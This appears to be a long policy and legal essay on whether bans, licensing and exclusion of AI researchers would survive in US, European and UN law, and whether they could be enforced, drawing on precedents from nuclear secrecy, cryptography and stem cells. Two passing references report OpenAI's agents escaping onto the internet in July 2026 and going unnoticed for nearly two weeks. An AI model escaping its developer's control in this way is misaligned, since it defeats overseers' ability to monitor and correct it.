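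Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train AI models, because engineers write them, read them and discuss them with one another. They think it probably does not protect model weights, because nobody discusses billions of numbers one by one and the numbers are instructions to a machine. They compare weights to machine-readable object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect, but the judges expressed no opinion on object code because Bernstein's case did not involve any. Their conclusion about weights is reasonable but has less support from precedent than they suggest. Academics also share weights to study them, and a lawyer could argue that this is a scientific exchange like Bernstein's.

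The student's paper and code would therefore probably count as speech. A company that wanted to release a trained model would have a weaker claim.

### Stopping a paper before it appears

American courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it happens, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country. The government could not meet that test just by showing that officials had classified the history.

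The best precedent for a ban on AI papers involves *The Progressive*, a small magazine. In 1979 it planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. One of its editors sent the Energy Department a copy to check the technical details. Officials answered that much of it was Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and offered to help rewrite those parts, but the magazine refused.

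Restricted Data covers "all data" about designing, making or using atomic weapons, unless officials have declassified it. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, explained that the government's theory was unusual because it applied even to information that nobody had stamped secret, leaked or taken from the government.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Judge Robert Warren found that the article could help a medium-sized country build one sooner, though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry. He reasoned that a mistake in blocking the article could be corrected later, but a mistake in allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation".

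The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. A newspaper then printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on Warren's decision, so other judges do not have to follow it.

Supporters of the draft treaty could borrow Warren's reasoning and argue that the student's method might also help somebody build a dangerous system sooner, and that if the system were superintelligent, nobody could correct the mistake. But the United States had exploded its first hydrogen bomb about 26 years before the case, and nobody doubted what one could do. Mark and Scher accept that there was no comparable demonstration for AI in 2025, and think a judge would want hard evidence. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives the government more to cite than it had then, though it is still far weaker evidence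 than a hydrogen bomb explosion. Warren also relied on a specific law Congress had passed about nuclear data, and no such law exists for AI.

Courts might uphold a much narrower secrecy law. Mark and Scher advise against blanket bans on research and would limit classification to information that poses a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Working instructions for getting a model to design a deadly virus might qualify, but a paper on cheaper training almost certainly would not.

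Congress could instead punish scientists after they published. That would avoid the special rule against prior restraints, but a law aimed at particular subjects would still face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a law no broader than necessary. The government would probably rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to teach peaceful dispute resolution to listed terrorist groups. The Court did not require proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States.

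Officials might also require scientists to submit papers for approval, as the export rules did with Bernstein. Such a scheme needs short deadlines and quick access to a judge, and the government has to justify any refusal. The rules in Bernstein's case failed because officials could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and because rejected applicants could not go to court. An American version of the treaty's Research Controls division would have to avoid both flaws.

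### Forbidding an experiment or a training run

A cap on training runs is much easier to defend because it applies to anyone who uses more than a certain amount of compute, whatever they hope to say with the result. If a court treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, it would apply the rational-basis test, which requires a legitimate aim and a rule that could rationally serve it. Judges will accept any plausible justification, even if it was not the lawmakers' real one. In 1955 the Supreme Court used this test to uphold an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription, though it admitted that the law might often be needless and wasteful.

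Mark and Scher find no fundamental right to innovate that would make the test stricter. An engineer may have an interest in building frontier models, but the opticians' interest in fitting glasses did not lead to a stricter test either.

Developers would answer that training a language model is a step towards speech because the model produces text. They could cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But that tax singled out the press, and a few large papers paid most of it, whereas a compute cap would apply equally to chatbots and to models that predict the shape of proteins.

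Even if judges agreed that the cap burdened speech, they would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial link to an important public interest. Mark and Scher list software rules that survived such challenges, including one used in a prosecution for exporting a program that simulated nuclear reactions. In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices assumed that the law affected speech, but accepted Congress's concern about China collecting Americans' data.

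The student's small experiments are a harder case. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects an experiment itself. A judge would see a congressional ban on all training runs above 10²⁵ operations as a limit on powerful machines, but might well see censorship if Congress banned a few hours of testing on university chips to keep people from learning from the results.

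The government would need authority from Congress for any limit it chose. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. In 2024, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license frontier models in general or classify AI research. The Sanders–Casar bill would solve that problem by creating a department for the purpose.

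The new department could still be too slow. An important regulation normally goes through two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with at least a month of public comment in between. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. The department would also have to give good reasons for each threshold, because courts can strike down a rule as arbitrary.

### Would scientists know what was a crime?

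A criminal law must tell ordinary people what it forbids, and it must not leave police and prosecutors to decide that for themselves. American courts strike down laws that fail this test as "void for vagueness".

Between 1986 and 2000, three federal appeals courts struck down research bans in Louisiana, Utah and Arizona that made it a crime to experiment on fetuses or fetal tissue. The term "experiment" was too vague for a criminal law because doctors could not tell where ordinary treatment or testing ended and an experiment began.

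Proposed AI laws vary a lot in how clear they are. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is clear, because an engineer can estimate beforehand how many operations a training run will take. "Deceiving humans" is far less clear, because a model that bluffs at poker also deceives humans. Under a ban on any method that makes AI cheaper, a mathematician would have to guess whether someone might one day use her theorem that way.

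Courts might also strike down a definition based on future danger. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. A ban on work likely to lead to superintelligence would require more guessing, because nobody has built a superintelligent machine.

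Lawmakers can reduce the vagueness problem by punishing only people who know what they are doing. The nuclear law applied only to people with "reason to believe" that the data would harm the United States or help a foreign country, and Judge Warren found the law clear enough. It also dealt with a recognisable kind of weapon.

### Requiring a licence to work

Frank Dent had treated patients in Newburg, West Virginia, since 1876. In 1882 the state began requiring doctors to have a degree from a reputable medical college, have ten years of practice, or pass an exam. The state board of health decided that Dent's college in Cincinnati was not reputable. He kept practicing without taking the exam, and a court fined him $50.

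In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a doctor's fine for practicing without a license. The Court accepted that every citizen has a right to pursue any lawful occupation and that a state can't take a profession away arbitrarily. But it held that a state may require skill and learning, as long as the requirements are relevant to the work and people can meet them through reasonable study, as Dent could have by passing the state's exam.

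Chinmayi Sharma's plan for licensed AI engineers should pass this test easily. A rule that admitted only graduates of five named universities might fail it, and a requirement to prove that superintelligence is safe would fail too, because applicants have no known way to learn how to do that. The plan's exemption for academic research and open-source code also helps, because it means that people who mainly write and publish, whom the First Amendment protects most strongly, don't need a licence.

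A legislature can also make good character a qualification for a profession. In *Hawker v. New York* (1898), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred anyone convicted of a felony from practising medicine, even though Hawker had served his sentence years before it was passed. In the same way, Congress could probably bar people convicted of stealing AI secrets from working on frontier models.

Once someone has a licence, the government needs a fair procedure to take it away. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), which Mark and Scher discuss, Georgia suspended the driving licence of an uninsured clergyman, who needed his car to visit his congregations, after a child cycled into it. The state refused to consider whether he was at fault. The Supreme Court held that he should have had a hearing first. An AI engineer facing disqualification would have at least as strong a claim, because she would lose her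 career. In an emergency the government could probably suspend her first and hold the hearing soon afterwards, as it can when someone is selling diseased food.

An engineer who lost her licence could probably still publish papers. American regulators revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an investment adviser after several convictions, then tried to stop him from publishing newsletters about shares. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that the licensing law did not cover ordinary publications such as his.

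### The engineer who lost his clearance

William Greene's case is much closer to an AI engineer's than Dent's is. Greene ran a company that built equipment for the American armed forces, and had helped design a rocket launcher and an electronic flight simulator. In 1951 officials revoked his security clearance because of alleged links with Communists in the 1940s. Greene said these people were friends of his former wife, and that he had visited the Soviet embassy to sell his company's products. Colleagues and military officers vouched for him. The government called no witnesses and relied on confidential reports that he never saw.

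The review board cleared him for secret work, but in 1953 the secretary of the navy overruled it without a hearing. The company had to dismiss him, and no one else would employ him as an aeronautical engineer.

In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Greene because neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorised officials to take away someone's profession without letting him confront his accusers. The Court did not decide whether such a procedure would be constitutional if authorised. The next year, President Eisenhower issued an order that gave contractors' staff a limited right to question witnesses.

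Later decisions have made Greene's victory look narrower. In 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Rachel Brawner, a cook whom a naval commander had barred from a gun factory on security grounds. The Court described Greene's case as one about missing authorisation. Brawner could still cook anywhere else, whereas Greene had been shut out of his whole field. In 1988 the Court held that nobody has a right to a security clearance and that judges should not normally second-guess a refusal.

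An engineer who failed government vetting for one sensitive project would therefore be unlikely to win in court. But an engineer who lost access to every frontier company in the country would be in Greene's position, and would have a good argument for seeing the evidence unless Congress had clearly allowed the government to withhold it.

### Laws that punish a named group

The Constitution also forbids Congress from passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes named or described people without a trial. Parliament had used such laws to execute its enemies, and the American states had used them against people loyal to the king.

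Archie Brown had worked on the San Francisco docks as an open Communist for more than 25 years. In 1959, to prevent political strikes, Congress made it a crime for anyone to hold union office while a member of the Communist Party or within five years of leaving it. Brown's fellow dockers kept electing him to their executive board, and a court sentenced him to six months in prison, although nobody alleged that he had ever proposed a political strike.

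In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a law that barred Communist Party members from holding union office. The Court held that Congress could forbid dangerous conduct, or set general conditions for a job and leave the courts to decide who met them, but could not itself decide that Communists were the dangerous people. The government argued that the law was meant to prevent harm rather than punish anyone, but the Court held that a preventive aim made no difference.

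Congress could not safely pass a law that barred former OpenAI employees, or everyone who had signed a manifesto in favour of superintelligence, from AI research. It could bar people who had broken a safety rule, provided they first had a fair hearing. The Bill of Attainder Clause mainly restrains legislatures, so it would be little help against a letter like the one Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic. People affected by such a letter would have to argue that Lutnick lacked the authority or had acted unfairly.

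### Non-citizens

Foreigners inside the United States have freedom of speech and a right to due process. The states also have little power to keep them out of ordinary professions. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that Connecticut could not bar a Dutch woman from becoming a lawyer because of her nationality.

The federal government has much more freedom than the states to restrict non-citizens' employment, because it controls immigration and foreign policy. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976) the Supreme Court struck down a rule that kept almost all non-citizens out of the federal civil service, but only because the agency that made it had no responsibility for those matters. President Ford then issued the same rule himself, and lower courts upheld it. A president who barred Chinese citizens from frontier AI companies would cite this history, although restricting private employment is a bigger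 step and export law may not authorise it.

Someone outside the country has almost no case. In 1972 the Supreme Court let the government refuse a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom several American universities had invited to speak. The professors who wanted to hear him had First Amendment rights, but the government needed only to give a reason that was legitimate on its face. If officials refused the student a visa, her supervisor would probably lose a First Amendment challenge for the same reason.

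### The European approach

European courts rely less on categories such as speech and conduct. They ask whether a restriction is proportionate, which usually involves these steps:

1. Does the restriction have a legitimate aim?
2. Can it help to achieve that aim?
3. Would a milder measure work as well?
4. Is the benefit worth the loss of freedom?

A ban on the student's paper might pass the first two steps, since preventing a catastrophe is a legitimate aim and secrecy could slow developers down. It would probably have difficulty with the third, because her lawyers would argue that governments could cap training runs instead of restricting her. The government would reply that methods that need less compute would eventually make any cap ineffective, so the case could depend on how soon judges expected that to happen.

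The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and gives everyone the right to pursue a freely chosen occupation. Any limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate. The Charter binds the EU's own institutions, and national governments only when they carry out EU law. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary's new conditions on foreign universities violated academic freedom. By then the conditions had already pushed the Central European University to move most of its teaching from Budapest to Vienna.

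Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects research even more strongly on paper. Article 5 contains no general permission to limit research, so the government must show that another constitutional value, such as human life, is at stake. This test is easier to meet than it sounds. Most research on human embryos has been a crime in Germany since 1991. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, which also applied to researchers, and held that lawmakers could act before scientists had settled the long-term risks. That ruling would help a government that feared superintelligence but could not prove the danger.

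Article 12 of Germany's Basic Law protects Germans' choice of occupation. In 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in favour of a pharmacist whom Bavaria had refused permission to open a shop because the area had enough pharmacies already. The court set three standards, with stricter ones for more severe restrictions. Lawmakers need only sensible reasons to regulate how people do a job, but they need an important public interest to require training for it. To impose a barrier that no applicant can overcome by effort, they must show a serious and highly probable danger. An exam for AI engineers would face the middle standard, while a quota on their numbers would face the strictest. Citizens of countries outside the EU have weaker protection under a more general article.

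Lithuania banned former KGB officers from many private jobs, including in banking and teaching, for ten years. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and also covers Britain, found the ban disproportionate, partly because it applied to private jobs regardless of how sensitive they were. A European ban on Chinese engineers at every AI company would face a similar objection, but a check on the few people who can copy a model's weights would be much easier to justify.

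British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare that it violates human rights, but Parliament can leave it in force. If Alex Sobel's bill became law, an engineer imprisoned under it might win such a declaration and still not be released.

### The UN covenant

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects everyone's right to benefit from science and the freedom to do research. Any limit a government imposes for the general welfare must have a basis in law and be compatible with the rights themselves.

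The UN committee that monitors the covenant explained Article 15 in 2020. It supports precaution where research might cause unacceptable harm, even if the science is uncertain, and counts threats to life and irreversible damage as unacceptable. It also warns that precaution should not block scientific progress. Both the institute that drafted the treaty and its critics could cite this explanation in their favor.

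The committee's opinions do not bind governments, and neither Britain nor China has accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to it. Article 47 of China's constitution protects scientific research, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating it, so a scientist there would have to persuade officials or the legislature.

The table separates settled law from predictions about how judges, or in the covenant's case the UN committee, would treat each measure for AI.

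| Measure | United States | EU and Germany | UN covenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidding publication | **Settled:** courts presume that prior restraints are invalid. **Prediction:** a general ban on AI papers fails; a narrow ban on instructions for mass killing may survive. | **Settled:** any limit on research must be proportionate. **Prediction:** a general ban fails; a narrow one may survive. | **Settled:** limits need a basis in law and must promote the general welfare. **Prediction:** the committee criticises a general ban. |
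| Forbidding an experiment or training run | **Settled:** ordinary economic rules need only a rational basis. **Prediction:** a cap on large runs survives if Congress passes it; a ban on small experiments is in doubt. | **Settled:** German lawmakers may restrict risky research before scientists agree on the danger. **Prediction:** a cap on large runs survives. | **Settled:** the same conditions as for publication. **Prediction:** the committee accepts a cap as a precaution. |
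| Requiring a licence | **Settled:** a state may demand relevant qualifications that people can reasonably attain. **Prediction:** a licence for commercial AI work survives; one for publishing research fails. | **Settled:** Germany may require training to protect an important public interest. **Prediction:** a fair exam survives; a quota probably fails. | **Settled:** the covenant also protects freely chosen work. **Prediction:** the committee accepts a licence open to everyone on equal terms. |
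| Excluding a named person or group | **Settled:** Congress may not punish people it names, but may set general grounds for exclusion. **Prediction:** individual vetting survives; a ban on foreign staff across the industry is in doubt. | **Settled:** the European Court of Human Rights rejected Lithuania's broad ban on former KGB officers. **Prediction:** checks for sensitive jobs survive; a ban by nationality across the industry fails. | **Settled:** the covenant forbids discrimination by national origin. **Prediction:** the committee criticises a ban on a whole nationality. |

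## Could a ban on individuals be enforced?

American courts would probably uphold a limit on large training runs and a sensible licensing law, but officials would still have to find the people who broke the rules. Sceptics think this is hopeless for AI research, because much of it consists of one person thinking, writing code and testing it on a laptop. A doctoral student working on a cheaper training method, for example, could run her first experiments at home, and to an observer they would look like coursework.

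Advocates of a ban reply that a researcher's idea becomes dangerous only when somebody uses it to train a large model, which takes thousands of chips. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) pointed out that one H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home. A data centre with 50,000 of them therefore uses as much as a town. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) revised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. They think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

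The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much a few people could achieve with fewer than 100 chips.

### Article IX of the draft treaty

Article VIII of the treaty restricts research, and Article IX sets out how to catch violators. Each country would need an agency to get to know the researchers working close to the limits, tell them what is restricted and punish violations. The agency would also run a secure channel where people could report forbidden discoveries they made by accident. The student could use it if she had not known that her method was restricted.

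Countries would also want to check on one another. The original text, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article IX*, suggests three ways to do this:

- Inspectors would interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work on something similar.
- They would monitor these people's "employment status and whereabouts".
- They would place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as a former AI laboratory that claimed to have switched to ordinary software. American nuclear power plants already have resident government inspectors.

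The November 2025 revision drops the word "whereabouts", so officials would keep track of people's jobs but not necessarily their movements. The United States and China, rather than an international agency, would now conduct the interviews and supply the auditors. The researcher's own government may supervise an interview to prevent misconduct. That could protect a Chinese researcher from bullying by American officials, but a researcher on a secret Chinese government project would be unlikely to admit it in front of a Chinese official.

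Whistleblowers might tell inspectors more. Article X would cancel any secrecy agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation, and would offer them and their families asylum. It would also allow inspections of suspicious sites at 24 hours' notice. In the revised text, however, an inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could apparently block inspections of its own sites.

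A ban is more practical if few people need watching. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 listed contributors to six leading models, then raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no such list. They think only a few hundred of these are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A government could keep track of 5,000 people with well-known employers, but a secret project could recruit from the other 65,000 conference attendees.

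In the talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described his list of methods as "a kitchen sink approach".

### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

The drafters' precedent for tracking employment is the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the centre, and a sister centre opened in Ukraine. Many of the scientists were desperate, and *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (Weiner, 2011) reports that staff at one leading nuclear weapons institute went five months without pay in 1996.

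The centres paid the scientists to do peaceful research, such as work on cancer drugs or nuclear safety. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, says senior scientists got $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian wage was about $4. The money went straight into their personal bank accounts. By 2012 the Moscow centre had spent more than $860 million on projects with about 74,000 participants, according to the National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center*.

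Even so, the centres could not keep track of most weapons scientists. In 2000 American-funded projects employed about 6,500 senior scientists, out of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000. Three-quarters of those 6,500 spent four and a half months or less on the projects that year, and GAO found that auditors had no right to track what the scientists did the rest of the time. American officials also relied on the scientists' governments to certify who had worked on weapons. Four military biology institutes in Russia never applied for money, so the Americans had no access to their staff. A similar programme at the US Energy Department paid some people who were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reports that about 15 per cent of the scientists in the cases auditors checked were born in 1970 or later.

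It is harder to say whether the payments stopped anyone from selling secrets. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a 2005 conference paper, describes a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. Roughly 20 per cent said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while those with Russian grants were not. This is encouraging, but the survey recorded only stated intentions, and scientists who sought Western grants may have been friendlier to the West to begin with.

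Some Soviet bioweapons scientists looked for foreign buyers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* recounts that Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Soviet bioweapons institute, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992. About 300 of his former colleagues in the Soviet programme emigrated, and nobody knew how many went to countries that wanted biological weapons. Scientists could also pass on what they knew without leaving Russia, which officials watching only for emigration would have missed. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. The Russian government closed the course in 1998 on security grounds.

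Weiner concludes that the American programmes sustained some scientists and institutes through the worst years but created few permanent jobs. The programmes also depended on Russia's consent. According to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw from the centre, and the centre's Moscow office closed in 2015.

A similar scheme for AI would be affordable. Paying 5,000 researchers $500,000 a year each to work on something else would cost $2.5 billion a year. That is about twice what the United States spent on former Soviet weapons experts between 1991 and 2008, but very little compared with what companies spend on AI data centres. The scheme would help with engineers who mainly want a good salary. But the Soviet scientists were a danger because they were poor, and many AI researchers are already rich and work on AI because they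 believe in it.

### Screening a million people

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that one million people have the skills to do restricted research and 200 of them are breaking the ban. Officials screen all one million using interviews, job records and intelligence reports. The screening catches 95 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

If 200 people in a population of 1 million violated the ban, and officials caught 190 of them but also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, they would flag about 10,200 people in total. Investigators would have to look into more than 50 people for each violator they found.

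Real screening is usually much less accurate. In 2003 the US National Research Council did a similar calculation for lie detectors, imagining 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag almost 1,600 innocent people.

Better targeting would help a great deal. If officials screened only the 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, and half of the violators worked there, the same screening would flag 95 violators and about 49 innocent people, so about two-thirds of those flagged would be guilty. But it would miss 105 violators, including all 100 who work elsewhere, and those 100 would most worry a government looking for a secret project.

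Officials could instead screen everyone and then check the 10,200 people they flagged a second time. If the second check were as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 180 violators and 100 innocent people would still be flagged. In practice the two checks would often make the same mistakes, because a start-up whose legal work resembles restricted research would look suspicious to both an interviewer and an intelligence analyst.

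The rules on dangerous germs mostly avoid this problem because officials screen only people who need access to the germs. Officials can screen AI researchers in the same way only if the government controls access to something the researchers need.

### Codes, bombs and genes

Governments and scientists have tried to restrain research before, and cryptography may be the closest parallel to AI algorithms. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a practical way for people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept the method secret until 1997, but this made little difference because three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently worked it out in 1977 and published it.

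The American export rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged in court led large software companies to sell weaker encryption abroad, but they had much less effect on individuals. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread overseas through the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case.

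Physicists also had trouble keeping nuclear research secret. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues not to publish results on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and the attempt collapsed. American journals began holding back such papers in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it.

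After the war, the Atomic Energy Act made weapons data secret, but a good physicist could work out much of it. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began an experiment in which young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a bomb from public sources. They had a credible design within about three years, but they could not have built it because they had no plutonium. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, in large part because plutonium and enriched uranium are difficult to make.

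Biologists had more success with a voluntary halt. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Almost all researchers in the West seem to have complied. The halt was easy to accept because it was narrow, came from leaders of the field and lasted only until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The National Institutes of Health then made such rules a condition of its grants. There were still lapses, as when scientists at the University of California, San Francisco admitted in 1977 that they had cloned a rat insulin gene using material the institutes had not yet approved.

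In the 1970s the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, despite having signed a treaty banning such weapons. Western governments did not grasp the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice any large secret AI project. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, gives reason to doubt this because it stayed hidden for about 15 years. They could reply that a germ laboratory looks much like a vaccine factory, whereas a frontier data centre needs as much electricity as a town and chips that very few factories can make. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, revealed the programme when he defected, which supports their plan to offer whistleblowers asylum.

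### How much compute does progress need?

Outsiders can rediscover ways to make training cheaper, just as they rediscovered Cocks's encryption method. A frontier training run is more like making plutonium because it requires a lot of specialized equipment. A ban could therefore focus on chips for as long as dangerous models need many of them.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A single advance can also cut the requirement sharply. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven. The cap also leaves little margin, because DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model released in January 2025, took only about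 four times the operations the cap allows.

But a cap would also slow the search for better methods if that search needs large experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, most of it on work other than the final training runs of released models. This suggests that leading companies use a lot of computing to find better methods. They may not need that much, though, since a company with plenty of chips has little reason to limit their use.

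Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would control chips without tracking researchers. In chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes a limit of 10²⁷ operations on the total computation that goes into any model's output, and a limit of 10²⁰ operations a second on the speed at which a model runs, roughly equal to 100,000 H100s at full speed. Chips could check their own location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licence. A handful of large companies would have to cooperate, and Aguirre thinks this approach would avoid "privacy-shattering surveillance".

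Aguirre says that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist a government that owned them and wanted to cheat, and think secure ones may take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they would put inspectors in the data centres. Aguirre also concedes that cheaper chips and better algorithms will make any compute limit harder to maintain.

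### When AI systems do the research

The case for tracking people depends on people doing the research. Scher warned in August 2025 that verification would be much harder once AI systems did most of the research. At the time, he and his colleagues did not think existing models were clearly able to speed up work on superintelligence substantially.

That assessment is now out of date. METR had already found in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI models could complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling about every seven months. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues noted that some large technology companies claimed AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. People still decide what to work on and pay for the chips, but they need to do much less of the work themselves.

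AI agents weaken controls on people. If a secret project replaces its 50 engineers with one who directs hundreds of agents, only one person could tell an inspector about it, and employment records would show only that she has an ordinary job. Disqualifying a brilliant engineer achieves less if a mediocre one with a good model can replace her. If ten million people could do restricted research with an agent's help, the screening in the earlier example would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them.

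A government that wanted to stop the research would therefore have to control who can use the most capable models and how many chips those people can run them on. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can easily cut off access to it, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. It could also log what people ask its agents to do, and refuse requests to improve training methods.

Monitoring how people use a model is harder than spotting a large training run. During training, thousands of chips have to exchange huge amounts of data, so inspectors could prevent training by connecting the chips with slow cables. Slow cables would hardly hinder AI agents doing research, because the agents can work separately and send each other short messages. To an inspector outside the building, a data centre running these agents might look the same as one answering customers' questions.

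Even AI companies do not see everything their own agents do. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had got onto the internet in July 2026.

None of this helps with models that developers have already published. The hobbyist can keep the one he downloaded and use it to research better training methods, and no company can cut off his access. A regulator could limit only the number of chips he has to run it.

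## Does exclusion reduce the work or move it elsewhere?

Even a perfectly enforced ban can fail if the people it excludes do the same work somewhere else. Suppose the American government bars the engineer in San Francisco from every frontier AI company in the country. Her project loses her, but within a few months she might be doing similar work in Toronto or Beijing. Displacement is this movement of restricted work to another place, employer or funder, and it determines how much a restriction achieves:

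*net reduction = work stopped − work that restarts elsewhere*

If a rule stops 100 projects and 70 of them restart abroad, the net reduction is 30.

No study appears to have measured whether barring researchers from AI work reduces the work or moves it elsewhere. Economists have studied displacement among stem-cell scientists, holders of skilled-worker visas, Chinese-born academics and inventors with non-compete clauses. It is hard to know what these people would have done without the restriction, so the best studies compare them with a similar group that it did not affect.

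### Stem cells after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists destroy embryos to obtain them. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on these cells to lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, as long as they kept that work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for. President Barack Obama lifted the limits in March 2009.

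*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compares embryonic stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, but the Bush policy applied only to stem cells. The paper counts later papers that cited 16 core papers on embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. If American scientists fell behind foreign ones in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

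American follow-on stem-cell research fell behind after the 2001 limits. In 2002 and 2003 it was 59 per cent lower than the comparison with other countries predicted. From 2004 to 2007 it was 29 per cent lower, and by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable. The 25 leading American research universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions did not. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists could also get round the limits by working with foreign colleagues, and papers with both American and foreign authors held up well after 2001.

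The 59 per cent is a relative figure, so faster work by foreign laboratories would have increased it even if no American had stopped working. It is therefore not a direct measure of "work stopped" in the formula. The study also can't fully separate the effect of the policy from that of the uncertainty before it. American output had already fallen by about half in 2001, and Bush announced the limits only in August of that year.

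*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted publications up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect on American research. Scientists based in the United States contributed to 34 per cent of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same as their share in RNA interference and slightly more than in other stem-cell research. The two studies can be reconciled because scientists published only 42 papers in the field's first five years, so a steep fall in those years barely affects the total for the whole decade.

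The location of the work did change. American states provided $250 million for embryonic stem-cell research in 2007. Publications then rose quickly in the states that had started funding the research early, such as California and Massachusetts, and declined in the states that never funded it. California accounted for 30 per cent of American publications in the field.

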